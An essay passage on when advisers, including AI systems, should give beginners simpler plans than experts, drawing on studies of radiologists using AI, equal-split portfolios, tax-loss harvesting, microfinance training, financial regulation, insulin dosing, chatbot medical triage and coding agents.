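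### Years of experience as a guide

An adviser could still tailor its help to users' years of experience, which are easy to ask about and which many professions already use to decide who needs supervision. In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts who benefits from AI. They studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates of how likely each of 15 abnormalities was. The effect varied a good deal among radiologists. With the AI, some radiologists' estimates moved closer to the correct probability by as much as 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, while others' moved further away by up to 1.3.

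Years of experience didn't predict which radiologists would benefit, and neither did a specialty in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools. When Yu and colleagues combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for those they expected to gain less. Similarly, Otis and colleagues found no sign that owners who already used ChatGPT every week benefited more from the assistant.

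Yu and colleagues found that even a radiologist's accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict how much the AI helped. They measured accuracy and benefit on separate X-rays. When they used the same X-rays for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more because of regression to the mean, which may also affect the Alibaba estimates. The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17 points.

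Experts can also make poor use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. By contrast, the low performers on Stall Catchers accepted most of the wrong recommendations they received.

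The radiology results suggest that years in the job are a poor basis for deciding who gets the simpler plan, since such a rule would have sorted these radiologists almost at random. Everyone in the study was a professional, so the results don't rule out using experience to tell a patient from a doctor. The study also didn't compare a simple strategy with a complex one. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. A hospital could run such a test, but a general-purpose assistant usually has little information beyond the conversation.

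## When should beginners get simpler financial plans?

An assistant asked about savings can often avoid judging the user's competence, because for many ordinary investment choices the simple plan is about as good for an expert as for a beginner.

### Splitting money equally

The best-known evidence concerns how to divide money among investments. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the mix with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. The calculation, called mean-variance optimization, requires estimates of each investment's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of investments moves together. The simple alternative is the 1/N rule, which is to divide the money equally among N investments and requires no estimates.

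In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the equal split with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. Most of the models were refinements of Markowitz's method designed to cope with unreliable estimates. None consistently beat the equal split on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio's uncertain one, or the amount of trading required. Errors in the estimates more than cancelled the theoretical gain from optimizing.

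Those errors can be large. Suppose a fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After ten years, the estimate of its average return has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points, so a fund that truly earns 7% a year can easily look like one that earns 1% or 13%. The optimizer puts extra money into whichever fund had the better decade, even if the difference was luck. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of investments, from 350 for a portfolio of 25 to 1,325 for one of 50. In simulations based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the optimizing models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

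A replication by Gelmini and Uberti (2024), *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, found that an equal split is still hard to beat. However, Benefits Canada, a trade publication, argued after the 2008 financial crisis that equal splits "fail to employ essential investment knowledge" and that better inputs and better handling of extreme losses can make optimization work. Several later papers reported rules that beat the equal split. But a rule's success on a few datasets may depend on which datasets were used, so Li judges such rules by their combined results across many.

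*The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, discusses a story the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer likes to tell, that Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally between investments. The story is weak evidence because Markowitz said he chose the equal split to avoid regret.

The equal split also leaves open which funds to split the money among. If four of the five funds on a menu hold stocks, the rule puts 80% into stocks, whether or not the saver can bear the risk. A beginner therefore needs someone to choose a sensible menu first. A target-date fund both chooses the investments and divides the money among them. DeMiguel and colleagues didn't test target-date funds, and the pension-fund analyst's five-fund mix with fixed shares isn't an optimized portfolio either. But their result undercuts the most obvious reason for giving the analyst a more elaborate plan. If even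 14 sophisticated models can't reliably beat an equal split, both the beginner and the analyst should get a simple plan.

AI assistants don't always give beginners a simple plan. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) describes a study that asked chatbots for stock picks much as an untrained household investor would. The resulting portfolios were poorly diversified and leaned toward companies in the news. They beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but the researchers didn't consider the returns extraordinary after accounting for trading costs and the sectors the chatbots favored, so a professional would have had little more reason than a beginner to buy them.

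### Where skill changes the answer

Skill matters more when a plan has deadlines, or when a mistake can cost more than the plan was likely to gain. Options, for example, give their owner the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price until a set date. An owner who correctly predicts the stock's direction can still lose everything they paid for the option if the price moves too late.

Borrowing to invest also takes skill, though skill matters less here. An American who borrows half the cost of a stock fund from a broker must normally keep a stake of at least 25% of the investment's current value. If the investment loses a third of its value, the stake falls to that minimum, and after any further fall the broker can demand more money or sell the investment. An expert is more likely to have cash ready for this, but expertise doesn't prevent the fall, and an expert who can't afford the loss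 shouldn't borrow either.

Tax planning gives a clearer crossover. Suppose a US investor bought a fund for $10,000 in an ordinary brokerage account, and it is now worth $7,000. The simple strategy is to keep it. The complex one, called tax-loss harvesting, is to sell it, put the $7,000 into a similar fund, and deduct the $3,000 loss from this year's taxable income. For someone who pays 24% on income and has no investment gains this year, the deduction saves $720. Part of that tax is only delayed, because the new fund's cost for tax purposes is $7,000. If the investor eventually sells at a profit, the taxable gain will be $3,000 larger. At a 15% rate, that adds $450 in tax, so tax-loss harvesting saves $270 overall if done properly.

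The typical mistake involves the wash-sale rule, which disallows the loss if the investor buys the same fund, or one that is "substantially identical", within 30 days before or after the sale. Purchases inside an individual retirement account count too. If the investor's retirement account buys $7,000 of the old fund that month, the $720 deduction disappears for good, but the later $450 bill remains. Compared with simply keeping the fund, success is worth $270 and failure costs $450, so the break-even chance of doing it properly is

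c = 450 / (270 + 450) = 0.625.

An accountant would easily exceed that break-even chance, but a beginner who has never heard of the rule might not. The break-even chance depends on when the investor will sell the new fund. If the sale is twenty years away, a $450 bill is worth only about $170 today at 5% interest, and the break-even chance falls to about 0.24. Many beginners could then reasonably try the strategy. An adviser can also raise a beginner's chances by asking whether any other account is buying the same fund, which may be a better response to inexperience than dropping the strategy.

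### Rules of thumb or accounting?

Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) ran the best direct test of simple against complex financial advice, reported in *Keeping It Simple*. They worked with ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that makes small loans mostly to people on low incomes. They studied 1,193 borrowers, 90% of them women, with businesses such as general stores and beauty salons. The median borrower had sales of about 85 US dollars a week.

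The researchers randomly offered 402 borrowers a course in standard accounting, 404 a course in rules of thumb, and 387 no course. Both courses met for three hours a week and began with the same three classes on saving, spending and debt. The accounting students then spent three weeks learning to record sales and expenses, combine daily records into monthly ones, and calculate profit. The rules-of-thumb students spent two weeks learning much simpler routines, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, paying themselves a fixed salary, and leaving an IOU whenever money moved between the drawers. At the end of the month, they could count the money in the business drawer to see how the business had done. The courses therefore taught different strategies, rather than the same strategy in different words.

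At least a year later, the rules of thumb had changed what owners did. Among owners offered no course, 58% kept accounting records and 50% kept separate accounts for business and home. Offering the simple course raised these shares by 11 and 12 percentage points. Offering the accounting course raised them by only 4 and 3 points, which could easily be chance. Fewer than half of those invited to either course attended any classes, so the effects on those who did were probably larger.

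Drexler and colleagues also compared owners by skill, counting an owner as more skilled if she had finished high school or had previous financial training. The table shows how each course changed results compared with no course. A reporting error is an inconsistency such as claiming higher sales in a bad week than in a good one. The revenue index combines several measures of sales and is expressed in standard deviations.

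| Result | Less skilled, rules of thumb | Less skilled, accounting | More skilled, rules of thumb | More skilled, accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners making any reporting error (percentage points) | −10 | +2 | −6 | −12 |
| Revenue index | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Sales in a bad week (Dominican pesos) | +533 | −1,503 | +1,378 | +577 |

For less skilled owners, the rules of thumb beat accounting on all three measures by margins unlikely to be due to chance. The accounting course seems to have harmed some of them, since their reported sales in bad weeks fell well below those of similar owners who got no course. The drop was even larger for the quarter of owners who started with the worst business practices. Drexler and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they could rule out. These owners may have wasted time on techniques they couldn't make work, or they may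 just have become more realistic about their sales.

The experiment found no statistically clear differences between the courses for more skilled owners. Drexler and colleagues conclude that trainers should match the course to the client, but their results give little reason to teach anyone accounting. The simple course was about as good for more skilled owners and better for everyone else. A bank choosing one course for all its clients could have taught the rules of thumb without any loss that this experiment could detect.

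Reporting errors are the only outcome for which the better course may have depended on the owner's skill. Accounting reduced these errors by about 7 points more than the rules of thumb did among more skilled owners, but by about 12 points less among less skilled owners. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference between the groups, but could easily produce the difference in the revenue index. A high-school diploma is also far from expertise, and professional bookkeepers might well have gained more from the longer course.

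The evidence that owners changed their habits is stronger than the evidence that they earned more. Across all owners, the revenue gain from the rules of thumb was 0.11 standard deviations, and the improvement in bad-week sales is clear only if the analysis adjusts for differences in starting sales. Some of the extra revenue probably came from competitors, because owners sold less when more of their neighbors in the same trade had been offered a course. Several storms also struck the country in 2007, and many of the businesses closed afterward.

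The experiment offers some evidence on whether good explanation can bring beginners up to the complex strategy. The researchers assigned half the owners in each course to receive visits from a trainer, who went over the material and checked their accounts at the business. The visits didn't clearly improve business practices after either the accounting course or the simpler one. The sample was small, so this isn't strong evidence that explanation fails.

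### Summaries for experts and beginners

AI makes it easy to adapt explanations to the reader, and *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists this among the technology's uses in investment research. Alex Kim, David Kim and three colleagues tested this approach in a 2024 paper, *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, which LeCompte describes in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. They classified participants as sophisticated or unsophisticated investors based on their answers to initial questions. Each participant then read about two similar, anonymized companies. Some read transcripts of calls in which managers discuss results with analysts. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, written either for people with little financial knowledge or for people with college-level knowledge and experience of buying stocks.

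Participants rated, from −5 to 5, how likely each company's earnings were to rise the next year, and divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two stocks and cash. *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (2024), Muhn's registration of what appears to be the same experiment, gives a target of 1,800 participants and explains the scoring. A rating of 3, for example, counts as an 80% chance of a rise, so it is off by 20 points if earnings rise and by 80 if they don't.

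Compared with raw transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's sophistication improved forecasts by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for unsophisticated ones. These figures combine the benefit of having any summary with the benefit of having the right one. If the simple summary helped everyone about equally, there would be no reason to write two. Measuring the benefit of matching requires comparing, within each group, investors who got the expert summary with those who got the simple one.

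There is also a reason to wait for a replication. In October 2025, three of the same researchers withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), a different paper on AI summaries, after a co-author couldn't reproduce its key results. The withdrawal doesn't show that anything is wrong with the later experiment.

Both kinds of summary left readers to decide what to buy, so the results, even if they hold up, are about information rather than recommendations. But they suggest that tailored explanations might widen the gap between experts and beginners. An adviser meant to help beginners may therefore have to change its recommendations as well as its explanations.

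### What the law does when a client falls short

Financial regulators have tied products to customers' competence for years. The EU's main law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), sets one test for firms that give advice and a milder one for firms that only carry out a client's orders. In the US, Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers' recommendations to ordinary customers since 2020, and a separate rule limits who can buy many private investments.

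| Rule | What counts | If the client falls short |
|---|---|---|
| EU suitability test, for advice | Knowledge and experience, finances, goals | The firm may not recommend the product |
| EU appropriateness test, for complex products bought without advice | Knowledge and experience | The firm must warn the client, who can usually still buy |
| US Regulation Best Interest | The customer's whole profile, including investment experience | The broker may not recommend the product, but the customer may still order it |
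| US accredited-investor rule | Income, wealth or certain professional licenses | Sellers of many private investments must turn the person away |

The first three rules mostly restrict what a firm recommends and leave the final choice to the client. US brokers face stricter rules for options. They may recommend an options trade only if they reasonably believe the customer can evaluate its risks and bear them financially. They must also approve a customer's account before the customer can trade options, even if the customer never asks for advice.

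In Europe, a client who decides to buy ordinary listed shares or a standard investment fund can generally do so without answering the appropriateness test's questions about knowledge. In 2023 the European Commission proposed also letting independent advisers skip those questions when they recommend only diversified, low-cost and non-complex products. This is consistent with the equal-split result, since an adviser who would recommend the same simple fund to everyone has little need to find out who is an expert.

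The accredited-investor rule controls access mostly by income and wealth. A person qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse, or with a net worth above $1 million excluding their home. A lottery winner who has never bought a stock can therefore qualify, while a pension-fund analyst earning $120,000 may not, although some licensed finance professionals have qualified regardless of income since 2020. Wealth shows that someone can survive a loss, but it is poor evidence that they can judge an investment. In July 2025 the House of Representatives voted to let people qualify by passing an exam.

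EU guidance on suitability tells firms not to rely on clients' own ratings of their knowledge. It suggests having clients demonstrate their competence by responding to practical examples.

Regulators have so far applied these rules to AI mainly through the firms that use it. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. A month later FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed special rules in 2023 for conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software, but withdrew them in June 2025.

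A general-purpose chatbot's position is less certain because its maker usually isn't licensed to give investment advice and doesn't present it as an adviser. The European authority warned investors in March 2025 against relying on such tools alone. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the US and the UK have asked AI for financial advice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of over 200 million people a month asking ChatGPT about personal finance.

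The stock-picking study that ThinkAdvisor covered suggests that AI platforms may need more oversight, or could offer formal investment services. A platform offering those services in the EU would have to ask about a client's knowledge and experience before recommending a fund. At present, a beginner can get a list of stocks from a chatbot without answering any questions.

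## When should patients and clinicians get different medical plans?

Doctors and patients often need different medical advice, and skill is only one of the reasons. A student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema should seek emergency care, because the cause may be bleeding around the brain. The doctor on duty at the hospital should examine the student and arrange a scan, because the doctor knows more, has a scanner and is responsible for the student's treatment. A doctor who got the same headache at the cinema should also seek emergency care, because they would have no scanner there.

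Laypeople and clinicians differ in role and equipment as well as competence. To isolate competence, an adviser would have to compare two patients with the same illness and goals, one of whom manages a treatment well while the other often makes mistakes. Insulin is a good example because patients usually choose and inject their own doses at home, and a wrong dose can harm them within hours.

### Two ways to dose insulin at meals

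Insulin lowers blood sugar. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it and have to take it for life. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some but respond to it poorly, and only some of them need injections. A full insulin plan combines long-acting insulin, usually once a day, with fast-acting insulin before each meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, falls and unconsciousness.

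The more complex way to choose a mealtime dose is carbohydrate counting. The patient estimates the grams of carbohydrate in the meal and divides by a personal ratio. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate needs 6 units. The simpler way is to inject a set dose before each meal and review it weekly. For example, if last week's blood sugar readings before lunch were mostly too high, the breakfast dose goes up.

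Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 40 mg/dL. A patient who mistakes a 60-gram meal for an 80-gram one injects 2 units too many and ends up 80 mg/dL too low, perhaps at 50 instead of 130. Anything below 70 counts as hypoglycemia. A set dose requires no estimate, but a patient who injects 6 units and then eats only 40 grams has also taken 2 units too many. Set doses therefore suit people who eat similar meals every day, and an adviser needs to ask about meals as well as skill.

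*Adjust to target in type 2 diabetes* (Bergenstal et al., 2008) compared the two methods in a 24-week randomized trial of 273 people with type 2 diabetes. One group was given set mealtime doses, and the other was given a ratio for carbohydrate counting. Both groups also took long-acting insulin and measured their own blood sugar. According to *Stepwise intensification of insulin therapy in Type 2 diabetes management*, the set doses and ratios were adjusted weekly based on the previous week's readings before lunch and dinner and at bedtime. The main outcome measure was A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. Most adults with diabetes aim for an A1C below 7%.

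| Result after 24 weeks | Set doses | Carbohydrate counting |
|---|---|---|
| Average A1C | 6.70% | 6.54% |
| Average fall in A1C (percentage points) | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Patients below 7.0% | 73.2% | 69.2% |
| Patients below 6.5% | 44.3% | 49.5% |

The differences in A1C could easily be due to chance. Severe hypoglycemia was rare and occurred at the same rate in both groups. Patients who counted used less insulin in total and tended to gain less weight, so counting may have had some advantages. But for the average patient in this trial, the simple method controlled blood sugar about as well as the complex one.

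Similar averages don't rule out a crossover, because the effects could cancel out if counting helped patients who were good at it and harmed those who weren't. There is a faint hint of this in the table, where counting brought more patients below 6.5% but fewer below 7.0%. That could happen if counting made results more varied, but it may also be chance.

### Type 1 diabetes and automatic pumps

Carbohydrate counting probably matters more in type 1 diabetes, where patients have little or no insulin of their own to make up for a dose that is too small. Krzymien and Ladyzynski (2019), in *Insulin in Type 1 and Type 2 Diabetes*, conclude that better blood sugar control after meals in type 1 depends mainly on matching the insulin dose to the meal. Very skilled patients might also account for fat and protein, which affect blood sugar too. In children with type 1 diabetes, adding 35 grams of fat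 to a meal can raise blood sugar by 41 mg/dL.

*Improved glycemic control with carbohydrate counting* (Philis-Tsimikas, Bode and colleagues, 2018) reports on a trial in type 1 diabetes that tailored the dosing method to patients' experience. For 26 weeks, patients who already counted carbohydrates continued to do so, while the rest used a simple dosing rule. The trial was designed to compare a faster-acting mealtime insulin with a standard one. The faster insulin lowered A1C by 0.19 percentage points more than the standard one among patients who counted, but the two did about equally well among those who used the simple rule. Perhaps only patients who matched their doses to their meals could benefit from the faster insulin. However, the researchers did this analysis after the fact and didn't assign the dosing methods at random, so the trial can't show which method was better for whom.

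New equipment may make the choice less important. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor tracks blood sugar and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump, often every five minutes. Most systems still rely on the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which needs only the user's weight to start and a rough description of each meal. In a trial of 34 adults, rough and exact meal entries led to similar results, with blood sugar in the target range 80.5% of the time with one and 77.7% with the other.

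Galeano and colleagues also describe a trial with 82 people aged 65 to 86, in which automated insulin delivery raised time in the target glucose range by 8.9 percentage points compared with a sensor and an ordinary pump. It was safe for participants with mild cognitive impairment. *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (Diabetes & Primary Care, 2025) summarizes the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, which recommend offering these systems to all adults with type 1 diabetes and to those with type 2 who take insulin. Automated delivery takes over the hardest steps, but users must still handle a failed sensor or a blocked tube. A beginner may therefore need training for those emergencies more than practice at counting carbohydrates.

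### When a plan becomes too hard to manage

Current guidance tells clinicians to fit treatment to what a patient can do. The ADA's *Older Adults* (2025), a short guide for primary care, recommends keeping a medication plan if the patient can perform its tasks, has help if needed, and seldom has hypoglycemia or sudden illnesses. It recommends simplifying the plan or reducing treatment after severe or repeated hypoglycemia, a decline in thinking or physical function, wide swings in blood sugar, or a major change in social circumstances, such as the death of a spouse who gave the injections. Most of these criteria concern how the patient is coping with the plan, so a retired engineer who keeps having hypoglycemia needs a new one, regardless of education.

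The ADA also explains how to simplify a plan with several injections a day.

1. Move the long-acting insulin from bedtime to morning, and adjust it by 2 units at a time according to a week of morning readings.
2. If mealtime doses are 10 units or less, stop them and add a drug other than insulin, such as metformin.
3. If mealtime doses are larger, halve them, add the other drug, and reduce the insulin further as the dose of that drug rises.
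4. Every two weeks, adjust the treatment according to readings before lunch and dinner.

A patient who once calculated an insulin dose before every meal may switch to one injection each morning and some tablets. People with type 1 diabetes can't safely give up mealtime insulin, but set doses, an automatic pump or help from a relative may simplify their treatment. *Geriatric aspects for the management of diabetes mellitus (Update 2023)*, a German-language guidance document, similarly recommends fitting insulin treatment to patients' abilities and social surroundings once they can no longer manage it properly.

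The ADA's guidance changes the goal of treatment as well as the method. It suggests an A1C below 7.0–7.5% for healthy older adults, but below 8.0% for those with mild to moderate cognitive impairment or difficulty with at least two everyday activities. The higher goal is meant to reduce the risk of hypoglycemia, while the single daily injection is simpler. A forgetful but otherwise healthy 50-year-old may need fewer injections without needing a higher goal. Forgetting injections doesn't mean a patient lacks the legal capacity to decide about treatment, so the patient should still have a say in both the goal and the method.

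Evidence from type 2 diabetes suggests that many people would do well on the simpler plan. *Individualized treatment of diabetes mellitus in older adults* describes a randomized trial in which some patients stayed on intensive insulin treatment while others switched to long-acting insulin combined with one of two newer kinds of drug. Blood sugar control was similar in all groups, but the patients who switched had less than half as much hypoglycemia as before. In an earlier study, the time older patients spent with low blood sugar fell from 277 to 97 minutes after they switched to simpler treatment, though the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

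Patients may also follow complex plans less consistently than their doctors assume. *iGlarlixi for the simplification of more complex insulin regimens* (2026) reports that missed insulin doses are common. In its study, switching to a combined drug reduced the typical number of daily injections from four to one, which is about 1,000 fewer a year. But some people prefer the predictability of their existing insulin plan or can't tolerate the newer drugs. *Insulin Deintensification After Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 (GLP-1)-Based Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes* therefore recommends the least burdensome plan that is safe, effective and acceptable to the patient, which isn't always the one with the fewest injections.

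For many people with type 2 diabetes, a simpler plan works about as well even for skilled patients, so this isn't a crossover. A crossover is more likely in type 1, where patients who count carbohydrates well probably gain from doing so and those who often miscount may be safer with set doses. The evidence for that is thinner. Kahkoska, Neumiller and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing to Meet the Needs of a Growing Older Adult Population*, note a lack of high-quality trials on treating older people with type 1 diabetes, and most guidelines for older adults focus on type 2.

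Most of this guidance also concerns people whose abilities are declining, so it applies imperfectly to beginners. Someone diagnosed last week may miscount carbohydrates as often as someone with early dementia, but will probably improve with practice. The ADA's 2026 chapter *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors* recommends education in managing diabetes for all patients at diagnosis, once a year, and whenever they miss their goals. An adviser could start a beginner on set doses while teaching them to count carbohydrates, and then offer the complex plan. A patient whose abilities are declining is more likely to stay on the simple plan permanently.

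### The case for simplifying for everyone

Some health experts would rather simplify for all patients than try to identify those who need it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this approach "health literacy universal precautions", borrowing a term from infection control. Hospital staff wear gloves with every patient because they can't tell who has a blood-borne disease. Likewise, the *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit* argues that clinicians should assume any patient might have trouble understanding health information, because they can't always tell who does.

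According to the toolkit's second edition (2015), only 12% of American adults have the skills to manage the demands of the country's health system, and stress or illness can impair even their skills. This is a serious problem for tailoring plans to a patient's expertise. An accountant with type 1 diabetes may count carbohydrates accurately for years but miscount during a fever, when blood sugar is also harder to control. An adviser who had correctly classified the accountant as an expert would then give the wrong advice. A simple plan for everyone would still work when a patient is ill or stressed, and the adviser wouldn't have to classify anyone.

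The 12% figure also gives a rough idea of how much skilled patients would have to lose before simplifying for everyone became a bad policy. If 12% of patients do better with the complex plan and the other 88% do better with the simple one, giving everyone the simple plan works better on average than giving everyone the complex one, unless each skilled patient loses more than about seven times what each of the others gains (88/12 ≈ 7.3). For a particular treatment, though, the skilled group may be much larger than 12%, especially after training.

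The third edition of AHRQ's toolkit asks clinicians to simplify communication, check that everyone has understood, and make health care easier to navigate, but it doesn't ask them to prescribe the simplest treatment to everyone. A clinician could follow all of this advice and still recommend carbohydrate counting to one patient and fixed insulin doses to another. Checking understanding could even help the clinician choose a plan for each patient. Asking every patient how much insulin they would take for a plate of pasta, for example, gives evidence of how well they can work out a dose.

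When clinicians use plain language with everyone, skilled patients lose little more than a few minutes hearing what they already know. Simplifying their treatment could have much bigger drawbacks. A patient with type 1 diabetes who counts carbohydrates well can skip lunch or eat a large dinner and adjust the dose, whereas fixed doses would require regular meals and might worsen blood sugar control. The comparison with gloves fails here, because gloves don't make the treatment less effective. Simplifying for everyone is therefore a strong policy for explanations, and for treatments where the simple plan is nearly as good, but a weaker one where skilled patients would lose a real benefit.

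### What laypeople do with a chatbot's diagnosis

Laypeople who ask an AI system about symptoms may struggle even when the system can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, including the student's headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

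The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
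| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better at choosing an action than people who used their usual sources, and they did worse at naming conditions. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

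The table shows that some of the loss occurred during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

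Participants lost even more when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so participants could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. The weaker business owners in Kenya seem to have had the same trouble.

On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That is fair for naming conditions with these models, but the groups did about equally well at choosing what action to take. The participants were acting out a scenario for a small payment. Someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models are also old, as participants used them between August and October 2024. Newer models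 have more medical knowledge and may respond with better questions, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher scores on medical tests may not mean better results for users. In their study, the models' performance on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how real people would do, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench.

A lay user probably needs a clear plan more than a list of possible diagnoses. For the student's headache, an assistant should first ask how suddenly the pain began and whether there is a fever or a stiff neck, since patients may not know which symptoms matter. It should then tell the student where to go and how soon, and briefly explain why. In less urgent cases, it should also say which changes would mean seeking help sooner. Bean and colleagues didn't test this format, and it helps only if the recommendation is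 right. The three models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, even when given the full scenario. Simply sending everyone to hospital would overload emergency departments and frighten people who only need rest.

A clinician can make better use of a longer list of possible diagnoses than a patient can, because a clinician can narrow it down with examinations and tests. If the user is known to be a clinician, for instance through a verified account, an assistant could reasonably provide the possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them. But clinical training doesn't guarantee that the list will help. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

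## When should beginners get simpler technical choices in coding?

In coding, an AI system can recommend a plan and then carry out most of it. *Coding agents* such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs, run commands and put the result online. A beginner can therefore own a complex system without having built any of it, and still be responsible for it a year later.

### Two ways to open a web shop

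Suppose a potter who has never programmed and a software engineer with ten years' experience each want a small web shop to sell handmade mugs. Each could use a hosted service that handles log-in, payments and customer data for a monthly fee, or have an agent build a custom shop with its own log-in code and database on a rented server.

| | Hosted service | Custom shop | What the difference depends on |
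|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A monthly fee, and often a share of sales | Lower fees, but more of the owner's time | Sales, and how fast the owner works |
| Flexibility | Whatever the provider offers | Whatever the owner can specify | Mostly the project |
| Security | The provider maintains the sensitive code | The owner has to find and fix flaws | Mostly competence |
| When something breaks | The owner waits for the provider | The owner repairs it or finds someone who can | Competence, and how long the shop can stay closed |

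Some invented figures show how the project and the owner's competence together affect the choice. Suppose a custom shop saves $400 a year in fees if nothing goes badly wrong, but a serious failure, such as a leak of customer data, leaves the owner $6,000 worse off. The potter has a 70% chance of avoiding such a failure for a year, and the engineer has a 97% chance. A custom shop could also let customers design their own mugs, which the hosted service doesn't allow. The table shows how the value of that feature affects which option is better for each owner.

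| Extra yearly profit from the feature | Break-even chance of avoiding failure | Potter's average gain from going custom | Engineer's average gain from going custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.94 | −$1,520 | +$208 |
| $1,500 | 0.76 | −$470 | +$1,663 |
| $4,000 | 0.58 | +$1,280 | +$4,088 |

If the feature is worth nothing, the engineer gains about $200 a year from a custom shop. An hour of upkeep a month would use that up at about $17 an hour, so most engineers should choose the hosted service too. If the feature is worth $1,500, the engineer should choose the custom shop and the potter should choose the hosted service. At $4,000, the custom shop is better on average even for the potter, if the potter can afford a 30% risk of losing $6,000. The project determines how competent an owner must be for a custom shop to be the better choice, so an assistant should find out what the shop has to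 do before considering the owner's competence.

These sums leave out the customers, who would suffer from a leak and had no say in how the owner built the shop. As a third option, the agent could build only the mug designer and connect it to hosted log-in and payments. The potter would keep the feature and avoid most of the steps where a mistake does lasting damage.

### What the agent leaves to the user

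Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The potter no longer needs to write code, but still has to decide what the shop should do, judge the result, approve risky actions and keep the shop running.

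Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert on a bookkeeping script by knowing exactly which rules it must enforce. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

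So a potter who knows how the shop should work may direct an agent nearly as well as a programmer. But Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly. "Verified" success also needed only some hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, so a shop that sells mugs but exposes every customer's address could qualify.

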